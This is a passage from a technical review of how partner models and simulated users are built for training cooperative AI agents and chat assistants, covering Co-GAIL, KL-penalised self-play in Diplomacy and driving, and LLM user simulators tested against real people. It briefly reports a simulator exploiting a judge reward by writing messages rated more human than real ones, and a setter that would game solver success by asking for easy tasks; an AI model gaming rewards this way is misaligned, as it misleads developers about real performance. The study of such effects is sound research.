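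where $h$ is the recent history, $\pi^H$ the human policy, $a^H$ an action by a recorded person, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are weights. The first term requires the recognition network to recover the code from the behaviour that the code produced, which is impossible if the human policy ignores it. The second term requires the human policy to reproduce recorded actions from the code that the network infers for them. This keeps rare strategies from disappearing, because the policy has to reproduce them too.

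When a real person takes over, the software discards the human policy. The recognition network then estimates the person's strategy as they act, and the robot adjusts to it.

The team recorded demonstrations of three simulated tasks: 60 of a game in which two players open rooms for each other to fetch treasure, 160 of the handover, and 120 of a task in which the players open a drawer and put an object inside. The team then tested the robots with their own simulated partners, with replays of people they had not trained on, and with four live participants, who each did 20 trials per method and task. The table compares Co-GAIL with ordinary multi-agent GAIL, and its last column averages the four participants' success rates.

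| Task | Method | Own partner | Replayed people | Live people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure game | Multi-agent GAIL | 78.5% | 30.0% | 52.5% |
| | Co-GAIL | 82.1% | 53.3% | 88.8% |
| Handover | Multi-agent GAIL | 99.2% | 23.7% | 32.5% |
| | Co-GAIL | 81.2% | 43.9% | 72.5% |
| Drawer | Multi-agent GAIL | 46.2% | 21.0% | 28.8% |
| | Co-GAIL | 31.6% | 40.0% | 61.3% |

In the handover task, ordinary multi-agent GAIL almost never failed with its own partner but failed about two-thirds of the time with people. Choosing the method with the higher agent-agent success would have been a mistake for both the handover and the drawer. Success was higher with live people than with replays, probably because a live person can move the object to where the robot is reaching.

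The variety seems to have mattered more than training the two sides together. Robots trained by GAIL with a frozen clone succeeded in 14% to 27% of replays, depending on the task. Ordinary multi-agent GAIL did 3 to 10 percentage points better, and Co-GAIL did 19 to 23 points better than ordinary multi-agent GAIL. With live people in the treasure game, ordinary multi-agent GAIL did worse than a cloned robot that had learned from the recordings without a partner model (52.5% compared with 62.5%).

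Only four people took part. They did not know which robot they were working with, and they tried the methods in random order. One of them had more success with a competing method in the handover task because they preferred the place where that robot expected the object. The team also chose which version of each agent to report by its success on the test replays, so the replay figures are somewhat too high. The frozen-clone method was not tested with people.

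### Inferring what the person wants

A partner model trained to imitate recordings of people has little data to guide its response when the learner does something no person would do. A model that represents the person's goals could still respond sensibly.

Researchers have developed this idea mainly for driving. Sadigh and colleagues built one of the first controllers that let a self-driving car take drivers' reactions into account (*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, 2016). *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) explains their driver model. A developer chooses features $\phi_i$ that a driver might care about, and inverse reinforcement learning estimates a weight $\theta_i$ for each one from human driving. The model then assumes that the driver chooses the actions with the highest total reward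 over a short planning horizon.

Write $u_R$ for the learner's planned actions and $u_H$ for the driver's. The predicted reaction to the learner's plan is

$$u_H^*(u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H}\sum_t\sum_i\theta_i\,\phi_i(s_t,u_H,u_R).$$

The learner can compare its own plans by the reactions they would cause. Suppose it wants to move into the lane in front of another driver. If that driver keeps the same speed, the danger is 0.5. If the driver brakes, the danger falls to 0.1 but the driver loses 0.6 units of time. With weights $\theta_D$ for danger and $\theta_T$ for time, braking is better for the driver when

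$$0.1\,\theta_D+0.6\,\theta_T<0.5\,\theta_D,\qquad\text{or}\qquad\theta_D>1.5\,\theta_T.$$

If the inferred weights satisfy this condition, the learner can change lanes and rely on the driver to brake. Without a model of the driver, it might wait a long time for a gap. But if the inference is wrong and the driver does not brake, the lane change causes the danger that braking was expected to prevent.

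### Why several rewards can explain the same behaviour

A recording in which the driver brakes shows only that $\theta_D$ is more than 1.5 times $\theta_T$. A ratio of 2 explains it as well as a ratio of 20, although drivers with these ratios would behave differently if braking caused a longer delay. More varied recordings narrow the range, but they don't cover situations that people never enter. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* notes that an algorithm can assign almost any reward in those situations, as long as the demonstrated behaviour still looks best.

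With two players, the inference also depends on what each expected the other to do. The calculation above assumes the driver is certain that the other car will change lanes. If the driver thinks the probability of a lane change is $q$, and there is no danger without one, braking is worthwhile only when $\theta_D>1.5\,\theta_T/q$.

Suppose the recorded driver did not brake. If the driver was certain that the car was coming, they gave danger at most 1.5 times as much weight as time. If they thought there was only a 10% chance of the car coming, they could have given danger up to 15 times as much weight. The recording fits both a reckless driver and a careful one who was taken by surprise, because it does not show what the driver expected.

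What each player knows matters for the same reason. In Woodward and colleagues' fruit game, a principal might walk to a lemon to collect it or to show the assistant which fruit to look for. An algorithm that assumes the assistant already knows which fruit to look for will treat the whole movement as an attempt to collect the lemon, and may overestimate how much the principal wanted it.

Even knowing exactly how the other player behaves does not settle the question. Suppose two people always keep left when they meet in a corridor. They may prefer the left, or they may care only about not colliding and expect the other to keep left. In the second case, keeping right would work just as well if both did it. Both explanations fit the same recordings, but they predict different reactions to a learner that keeps right. A person with no preference would soon switch sides, while someone who strongly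 prefers the left might wait for the learner to move.

Each of these stable combinations, in which neither player gains by changing alone, is a *Nash equilibrium*. The proof behind multi-agent GAIL, which shows that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning matches the demonstrators, requires the assumption that the inferred rewards have a single equilibrium. With one player, a standard preference for more random policies makes the solution unique, but with several players the solution may not be unique even with this preference.

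Researchers have addressed some of these problems by making driver models less rigid. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning* (2021) infers a distribution of rewards for a driver following another car, and reports that the resulting model imitates the driver better than one with a single fixed reward. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assumes that drivers imagine several possible paths, evaluate them and pick one. It also tests the effect of including the driver's awareness of other cars in the reward. Both approaches allow for variation in human behaviour, but neither reveals what a driver believed about the other car.

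In 2021, *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* noted that this type of model was becoming more popular but that nobody had previously validated one. A model can fit recorded driving well and still be wrong about how drivers react to an automated car, so a developer who relies on its predictions of those reactions needs to test them directly.

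### Improving a clone with a KL penalty

If the task has a score, the partner model can learn from it and avoid some of the mistakes that remain after behavioral cloning. But it may then stop behaving like a person, as agents trained by pure self-play do. A *KL penalty* limits this by lowering the partner's reward as its action probabilities move further from those of a model trained to imitate humans.

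Write $\tau(a)$ for the clone's probability of choosing action $a$, $\pi(a)$ for the partner's, and $Q(a)$ for the total future reward the partner expects after $a$. The partner maximises

$$F(\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(a)-\lambda\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$, which is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the difference is penalized.

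To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b\tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}.$$

Solving for $Q(a)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$F(\pi)=\lambda\ln Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore proportional to the human probability times $e^{Q/\lambda}$.

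Suppose people choose B 20% of the time and A otherwise, and B is worth 1 more than A. The middle column of the table shows how often the partner chooses B.

| $\lambda$ | Penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ | Penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 92% |

With $\lambda=10$, the partner makes nearly the same choices as people, including their mistakes. With $\lambda=0.1$, it almost always chooses the better action. The partner never takes an action that people never take, whatever that action is worth, but a weak penalty can make a rare human action common. If people choose an action once in 10,000 decisions and it is worth 1 more than the alternative, the partner chooses it 0.03% of the time at $\lambda=1$ and 69% of the time at $\lambda=0.1$.

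Some developers measure the divergence in the opposite direction, as in the last column. The best policy is then $\pi(a)=\lambda\tau(a)/(\nu-Q(a))$, where $\nu$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This penalty becomes very large when the partner almost stops doing something that people often do, so even at $\lambda=0.1$ the partner still chooses A 8% of the time. That may be useful in a training partner, because the learner keeps encountering the less effective choice.

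### Diplomacy agents anchored to human play

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. All players write down their moves and reveal them at the same time. A player can use its units to support another player's attack, and winning usually takes some cooperation. In the *no-press* version, players cannot send messages, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

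Pure self-play is a poor way to keep a partner model human-like. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that two earlier self-play agents predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of human moves. Agents trained to imitate human players predicted those moves much better but played badly.

The researchers therefore added the KL penalty to planning. Before every move, the software considers likely moves for all players and searches for a stable combination, while penalising each player for departing from the clone. With $\lambda=0.1$, the agent predicted human moves about as accurately as the clone did, but scored 1.4 times as much in games against six clones. With $\lambda=0.001$, it scored about 5% more than an agent that planned without a penalty, and also predicted human moves better. Staying close to human play therefore made the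 agent stronger, at least among players modelled on people.

In chess and Go, adding planning to cloning predicted people's moves better than cloning alone. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for strong chess players and from 57.8% to 58.5% for professional Go players. These gains are small but make sense, because strong players think ahead and a clone has to imitate their moves without planning. The same search settings also made the agents much stronger.

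*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combines this kind of planning with reinforcement learning. Its agent, Diplodocus, models the players with a range of values of $\lambda$. Modelled players with a high value stay close to the clone, while those with a low value depart from it to make better moves. The agent uses a low value when choosing its own move, so it plays strongly against a varied group of human-like players. Using different values lets the partner model resemble people while the learner responds well to them.

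The team ran 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. The team also had agents play in groups drawn from a pool of different agents. With seven players, an equal share of the score would be 14.3%. The margins are standard errors.

| Agent | How it trained | Score with people | Score with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
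| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger penalty | 27% ± 4% | 28% ± 1% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a wider range of penalties | 26% ± 4% | 29% ± 1% |
| BRBot | Reinforcement learning with frozen clones | 23% ± 4% | 18% ± 1% |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 13% ± 1% |

Both versions of Diplodocus scored higher than every person who played more than two games. They also scored about twice as much as DORA, which is good evidence for using human data. The comparison with BRBot is less certain. BRBot trained against frozen clones, so any advantage over it would show the value of improving the partner model. Diplodocus led BRBot by at least 10 points in games with other agents, but by only 3 or 4 points in games with people, which is less than the uncertainty in the difference. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that the tournament alone does not clearly separate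 Diplodocus from BRBot.

They offered two explanations for why an improved partner might help. People make very bad moves less often than their clones do, so an agent trained with clones may learn to rely on mistakes that people rarely make. The agent may also adapt too closely to a particular clone.

Another experiment supports keeping the penalty throughout training. An agent started as a model cloned from human play and then trained by self-play without a penalty. It predicted human moves less and less well as training continued, so starting from human play was not enough to preserve human conventions.

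### Simulated road users

Developers of self-driving cars need simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians that respond realistically to the car. These play the same role as partner models, and several recent projects train them with KL penalties. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, describes anchoring self-play to human data as critical, because the simulated traffic is supposed to be realistic rather than optimal.

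Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, studied how much human data the penalty requires. They trained a clone on recorded driving and froze it. A new policy then learned by self-play, with copies of it controlling all road users. Each copy received 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. The penalty was $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$, the version that preserves more of people's usual choices.

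This penalty in effect trains the new policy to imitate the cloned policy in the situations that the new policy reaches. The method resembles DAgger, except that the expert is the cloned network, which may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. The researchers found that the final policies drove much better than the clones, so the reward must have corrected some of those errors, but they could not say exactly how.

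The table compares this method with pure self-play and with SMART, a model that imitates all the road users in a scene and that the researchers had also fine-tuned in simulation. In the replay test, the policy controlled one car while the rest of the traffic followed recordings.

| Method | Human driving used | Collisions it caused in replay | Collisions in self-play | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
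| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.725 |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 9.5% | Not given |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 6.1% | 0.755 |

Thirty minutes of driving was enough to cut the collisions caused by the car to a third. With the penalty, the car also took longer to reach its destination, at 64 time steps compared with 38 for pure self-play. Its position along the road was on average 5.6 metres from the recorded driver's, instead of 13.3 metres.

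The improvement had limits. The penalised policy left the road slightly more often than the self-play policy in the replay test (1.4% compared with 0.6%). With ten minutes of human data, it was in more collisions overall than the self-play policy but caused fewer. Adding data beyond 30 minutes did not improve the realism score, and SMART remained the most realistic.

SMART's high collision rate in self-play suggests that imitating everyone at once does not prevent errors from accumulating when several copies interact. But SMART also left the road in more than half of the self-play tests, however much data it was trained on. After training on all the data, it left the road in only 1.1% of the replay tests. Some of its failures may therefore come from a poor fit with this simulator rather than from interaction with other copies.

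Good results in the replay test, where traffic cannot react, do not guarantee good results with traffic that can react. Policies that trained directly with replayed traffic caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replay tests, fewer than any other method. When copies of these policies shared the road, the figure rose to 0.8–1.2%. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested with rule-based drivers that react, but not with people, and they left open how well these results would transfer to real roads.

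*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger model of human traffic as the reference. The reference model receives the whole scene as input, while the policy it guides receives only what one road user can observe. Training applies a KL penalty to the policy and adds a reward of $\ln\tau(a)$ for each action, so common human actions are rewarded more. On the same kind of realism measure, the policy scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model. It also ran about ten times as fast as the imitation models, which is useful when a developer needs millions of simulated encounters.

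The extra reward makes rare behaviour less likely. For a single decision, adding $\alpha\ln\tau(a)$ to the reward and using a penalty of strength $\beta$ gives

$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}.$$

If $\alpha=\beta$ and two actions are equally good, an 80–20 split among people becomes a 94–6 split in the policy. That may improve the average realism of the traffic, but it gives a learner less practice with unusual drivers. The vehicle experiments also used recorded pedestrians and cyclists during training, so the penalty may not fully explain the human-like behaviour, as Cornelisse and colleagues point out.

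### Choosing a training method

The methods require different things from the developer, and they fail in different ways.

| Method | What it requires | How it can fail | Results with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating both players | Recordings of both players and an environment for practice | The pair settles on a few easy strategies | Co-GAIL did well in simulation with four people |
| Inferring the person's reward | Recordings, a choice of features, and assumptions about what each player knows and expects | A wrong reward fits the recordings but predicts the wrong reaction to the learner | In 2021, researchers still described this type of driver model as unvalidated |
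| KL penalty | A clone and a score | A strong penalty keeps the clone's mistakes, and a weak one allows inhuman play | Diplodocus did well in a tournament with 62 people |

The KL penalty has the best evidence, but that evidence comes from games and driving, where a program can compute the score. A Playroom setter has no such score, and using the solver's success instead would reward the setter for asking for easy things.

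Suppose people give an easy and a hard instruction equally often, and the solver succeeds in 90% of the easy episodes and 30% of the hard ones. With $\lambda=0.5$, the best setter policy gives the hard instruction only 23% of the time. The solver would then get less practice at what it does badly, while its success rate in training would rise. A stronger penalty reduces this effect but also leaves more of the clone's errors uncorrected. For this kind of setter, joint imitation with some protection for rare strategies is easier to justify, because it needs no score and rewards the setter for asking for hard things as often as people do.

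## Using a language model as the human partner

Chat assistants need practice in long conversations, but few developers can hire enough people to hold them, a problem the Playroom team also had. Many developers now instruct a language model to play the user instead. This model, called a *user simulator*, is the partner model, and the assistant is the learner.

A language model can write a believable request from the start, whereas a Playroom setter first had to learn English from recordings. But most language models were trained to be helpful assistants, and people asking for help behave differently from assistants.

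### Simulated callers before language models

The idea comes from spoken dialogue systems, programs that people talk to in order to get something done. Researchers wanted these systems to learn what to say next through reinforcement learning. A survey by Pietquin and Hastie explains that this takes more dialogues than existing collections contain, so researchers simulated the users.

Early user simulators often chose labels instead of writing sentences. In *Learning user simulations for information state update dialogue systems*, Georgila, Henderson and Lemon (2005) used supervised learning to predict the user's next action from features of the dialogue so far. Each action paired a type of speech act with the task it concerned. This is behavioural cloning with a very small set of actions.

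A few years later, Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues (2011), in *User simulation in dialogue systems using inverse reinforcement learning*, noted that existing simulators mainly reproduced the statistics of a reference collection, and proposed inferring a reward from the recorded users instead. A follow-up, *Behavior Specific User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, used the method to find and simulate several kinds of user, because a simulator trained on all users together behaves like a generic user who may not resemble any real one. Pietquin (2013), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for interactive systems*, also applied it to co-adaptation, in which the person and the machine adjust to each other.

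### Instructions for playing a user

The most common simulator today is an assistant model prompted to play the user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tests one version in which the prompt states the user's goal and instructs the model to role-play a human user without giving too much detail. The assistant talking to the simulator never sees the goal and has to work it out from the messages. The conversation ends when the simulator outputs a special marker or after five user messages, which is enough for 91% of the real conversations in the paper's data.

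Suh and colleagues also tried two refinements. One starts with a real person's message and lets the model continue from there. The other adds a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user who expects short answers.

The amount of detail in the goal also matters. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that they could not direct a simulator towards a particular task without giving it a goal, but a simulator given a complete description mostly repeated it. They therefore used a summary of the overall aim without the details. This works for open-ended chat, but a simulated customer who has to return a particular order needs the order number, so customer-service tests use much more detailed instructions.

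### How an assistant learns from a simulated conversation

Developers often train assistants by rewarding each reply separately. A clarifying question then gets little reward, because it doesn't immediately give the user anything useful. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards a reply based on how the rest of the conversation turns out.

For example, the simulator's hidden goal might be a light-hearted article about optimism with some personal stories, while its first message asks only for an article about staying optimistic. If the assistant immediately wrote a formal draft, the simulator would complain that it was too stiff, and the assistant would have to rewrite it. If the assistant first asked about the tone and whether to include anecdotes, the simulator would answer from its hidden goal, receive a suitable draft, and end the conversation.

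To compare the two replies, the software continues the conversation from each of them several times, with the simulator as the user, and averages the results:

$$\text{reward}(m)=\mathbb{E}\big[S-\min(\lambda N,1)+E\big].$$

Here, $m$ is the reply, $S$ measures how well the final result meets the goal, $N$ is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and $E$ is another language model's score, between 0 and 1, for how engaging the conversation was. The expectation is over possible continuations. Simulating them to the end would take a lot of computation, so the software simulates only the next few turns.

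Suppose $\lambda$ subtracts 0.1 from the total for every 1,000 tokens. Drafting first leads to a document score of 0.30, 3,000 tokens and an engagement mark of 0.40, for a total of $0.30-0.30+0.40=0.40$. Asking a question first leads to 0.35, 2,000 tokens and 0.80, for a total of $0.35-0.20+0.80=0.95$. Reinforcement learning therefore makes the model more likely to ask the question, although the question contains no part of the article. Of the 0.55 difference, 0.40 comes from the engagement mark, 0.10 from using fewer tokens and only 0.05 from a better document.

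The advantage also depends on the simulator giving a useful answer. A person might ignore the question or say that they don't mind.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The table compares the original model, the same model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions, and one of the trained versions. Document scores measure overlap with a target article, and another language model judged interactivity.

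| Assistant | Document score | Code passing tests | Maths answers correct | Interactivity when editing documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| Trained with simulated users | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

Interactivity improved far more than task results. This is not surprising, because the reward included a score for much the same quality. The tests also used the same kind of simulated users that the assistant had trained with.

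The team therefore also had 201 people write documents with an assistant. Compared with conventionally trained assistants, the new one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. So a prompted simulator can be good enough to train an assistant that people prefer.

### Training a model on real users' messages

Naous and colleagues also used behavioural cloning, with words as the actions, to train a user simulator called UserLM. They swapped the roles in recorded conversations, so the model learned to predict the user's next message, rather than the assistant's reply, from the user's goal and the conversation so far. It also learned to output a marker that ends the conversation after the assistant's last reply.

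The data came from WildChat, a collection of conversations between ChatGPT and its users. Removing near-duplicates left the team with 384,336 English conversations. The team used GPT-4o to summarize what each user wanted. It kept all of a person's conversations in the same part of the data, so that the model could not do well in testing just by having learned that person's habits.

The team first measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average cloning loss per token, which is lower when a model predicts the real messages better. On conversations from a different dataset, UserLM with 8 billion parameters scored 7.42. A prompted assistant model of the same size scored 36.29, and a smaller one scored 20.80. Training a model as an assistant seems to make it worse at predicting users, since UserLM also did better when the team started from a plain language model than from one already tuned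 as an assistant.

The next table compares UserLM with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that the team prompted to act as a user. All figures are out of 100.

| Measure | GPT-4o as user | UserLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Word overlap with the stated goal | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Accuracy in ending conversations where people did | 1.4 | 63.5 | Not applicable |
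| Confidence of an AI-text detector that a person wrote the message | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9 | 94.0 | Not measured |
| Keeping to the goal when offered something else | 71.0 | 94.7 | Not measured |

One of the largest differences is that prompted assistants almost never end a conversation, although their instructions tell them how. An assistant that trains with them therefore gets little practice with people who leave. To test whether a simulator stays in its role, the team had the simulated user ask a multiple-choice question. The assistant then said that it did not know and asked the user for the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it often reverted to acting as an assistant and tried to answer the question.

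A GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6% on short maths and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues take the lower figure as the more realistic estimate. They may be right, but no human users did these 65 tasks for comparison. Some of the drop could also have nothing to do with realism, because UserLM passed on somewhat less of the required information than the GPT-4o simulator did and far more often added demands that were not in the goal (43.8% compared with 1.1%).

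### Whether a better simulator trains a better assistant

Suh and colleagues tested this directly. They trained copies of one small, 3-billion-parameter assistant and changed only the simulated user. All the simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model, either prompted to role-play or trained on WildChat users with the same approach as UserLM. Two other language models read each finished conversation and the hidden goal, then gave the assistant its reward.

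The team then tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of difficult real requests, each with a checklist for judging the reply. It also tested the assistants with a new simulator, fine-tuned on conversations that the training simulators had not used. In the last test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side, and chose the better reply at each turn.

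| Training partner | WildBench items satisfied | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with new fine-tuned simulator | Preferred by people to untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 68.5 | 61.1 | Not applicable |
| Role-playing model | 53.6% | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Role-playing model with personas | 57.7% | 87.6 | 76.8 | Not tested |
| Model trained on real users | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

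People liked the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator no better than the untrained one, even though its score with that simulator rose by 20 points. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing simulator. Both advantages are modest but statistically significant.

A test with the role-playing simulator could not have revealed this, because the two trained assistants scored almost the same. The new fine-tuned simulator correctly ranked the better assistant first, but it also predicted a 12-point gain from role-play training that people did not notice. This error may come from the judges rather than the simulator, since the two language models used as judges had also provided the training rewards.

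A larger simulator helped only when it had learned from real users. The assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained one on 75.0% of WildBench tasks, compared with 68.4% for the assistant trained with the 14-billion-parameter version. Larger role-playing models brought no significant improvement. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger model writes more fluently but no more like a typical user.

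Their result seems to conflict with that of Wu and colleagues, who trained with a role-playing simulator and did find an improvement with people. The two projects used different assistants and rewards, and Wu and colleagues also told their simulator to copy the user's earlier style and show typical user behaviour. The tests also differed, because in Suh and colleagues' study the conversation always continued from the reply the person had chosen. Each assistant therefore often had to build on the other's work, which makes it harder to see the benefit of a strategy that takes several turns. Role-playing simulators can evidently be useful, but a high score with one is weak evidence that people will benefit.

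### Simulated and real customers on the same tasks

The most direct comparisons use τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents. The agent can look up and change records in a database and must follow company rules. The simulated customer is told, for example, which flight to book or which item to return. At the end, software checks whether the database contains the right changes. Researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person and keep everything else the same.

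Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, did this with 18 shopping tasks and participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used all 165 shopping and airline tasks, 451 people and 31 simulators. The table shows how often certain features appeared in the customer's messages. Zhou and colleagues' figures are for GPT-4o as the customer.

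| Feature of the message | Simulated customers | People | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a question | 18.8% | 9.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Contains polite wording | 39.2% | 19.9% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Contains polite wording | 49.0% | 15.3% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Is short | 1.0% | 29.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Expresses uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Changes strategy | 19.1% | 8.4% | Zhou and colleagues |

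Simulated customers also tend to give all the details at once, such as their full name, email address and order number, whereas a person might first say only that they need help with a return. When the agent makes a mistake, people are more likely to blame the agent, while simulated customers more often politely try a different approach. Zhou and colleagues counted these features with word lists and text patterns, so the figures for reactions to mistakes are approximate.

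The studies agree less about message length. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated and human customers wrote about the same number of words per message on average. Both findings could be correct, because a customer who alternates between one word and a long paragraph can average the same length as one who always writes two sentences.

An agent's success rate with simulated users can be higher or lower than its rate with people. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. It was lower with the four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation, which the researchers attribute to those models' difficulty in following complicated instructions.

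The simulator can change the result even when the agent stays the same. Seshadri and colleagues found that a GPT-4o agent succeeded in 67.0% of shopping tasks with one version of Claude Sonnet as the customer and in 75.9% with a later version. A developer who replaced the simulator between two tests could mistake the higher success rate for an improvement in the agent.

An average can also hide large errors that cancel out. Seshadri and colleagues grouped tasks into six levels of difficulty by how many times the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, then chose equal numbers from each level. This fixed the simulated average at 50%, close to the 45.2% that the agent achieved with people in the United States. But the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had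 succeeded in three of the five simulated attempts.

Chance probably explains part of the first difference. An agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time ($0.8^5=0.33$), so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably just difficult. The second difference is harder to explain by chance. The agent's average over all the shopping tasks was 67.8% with the same simulator, so repeating the 60% tasks should, if anything, give a slightly higher result.

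The causes of failure also differed between simulated and human customers. In 45 failed conversations of each kind, the researchers blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of those with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the customer alone in 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. A developer who looked only at simulated failures would spend more effort on the agent's execution and less on helping it deal with customers who forget or misunderstand something.

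In both studies, however, the people were playing a role. Someone returning an imaginary lamp may care less about the details than a customer who paid for a real one, so some of the human errors may come from the role-play.

No single simulator can match every group of people either. In the United States, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were also worse at predicting outcomes for the second group. Differences between the four countries were not significant.

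These studies do not settle whether simulators rank agents correctly, because each tested people with only one agent (GPT-4o for Seshadri and colleagues, GPT-5.2 for Zhou and colleagues). The writing study by Suh and colleagues offers some evidence, but it tested only three assistants with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking stays the same.

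Better instructions do not reliably make a simulator more like people. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on the differences they had found and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to people's, but GPT-5-mini's overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Seshadri and colleagues had more success telling simulated customers to be less polite, which brought the results closer to those of some groups the simulator had represented badly.

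A language model is also a poor replacement for the person as a judge. In ratings given after the conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more human-like than participants did, and rated users as more likely to want to use it again. The database check was also a poor substitute for people's opinions. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. People can overlook a wrong database entry, so they aren't always right about whether the task succeeded, but the check clearly measures something other than their experience.

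### Rewarding a simulator for passing as human

Simulators trained on real users' messages sound more natural but often fail to follow detailed instructions. UserLM wrote convincing openings to general conversations, but in τ-bench it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues gave it an overall score of 62.0 for similarity to people, below GPT-4o's 71.2 and the 92.7 they got by comparing one group of people with another.

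Two recent projects try to keep the natural style by adding a reward similar to GAIL's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, use a language model as the judge. It reads a person's earlier messages and two possible next messages, one real and one from the simulator, and rates which is more likely to be the person's. A score of 1 favours the real message strongly, 4 means that the judge cannot tell, and 7 favours the simulator strongly. The reward is

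$$\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6},$$

where $s$ is the score. In early experiments, the simulator learned to write messages that the judge found more human than the real ones, so the researchers stopped increasing the reward above a score of 5. A message that the judge cannot distinguish earns 0.5, and one that it finds slightly more convincing than the real message still earns 0.67.

The researchers showed pairs of messages to 360 people. A perfect imitation would be chosen half the time.

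| Simulator | Chosen over the real message in chats | Chosen over the real message on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on users' messages only | 49% | 41% |
| Also rewarded for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Also rewarded for passing as the user | 57% | 50% |

The Reddit result is an improvement over plain imitation, although the reward for similar content did about as well. In chats, the first two simulators were already at chance. The 57% means that people found the simulated messages *more* believable than the real ones, which the cap still allows. It does not show that the simulator resembles users more closely. The test also covered only single messages, so it could not show whether the simulator would behave like a person over a whole conversation.

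Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, reward complete conversations. They start with a clone of WildChat users and continue with reinforcement learning. The reward is

$$r=q\,(c+n+e).$$

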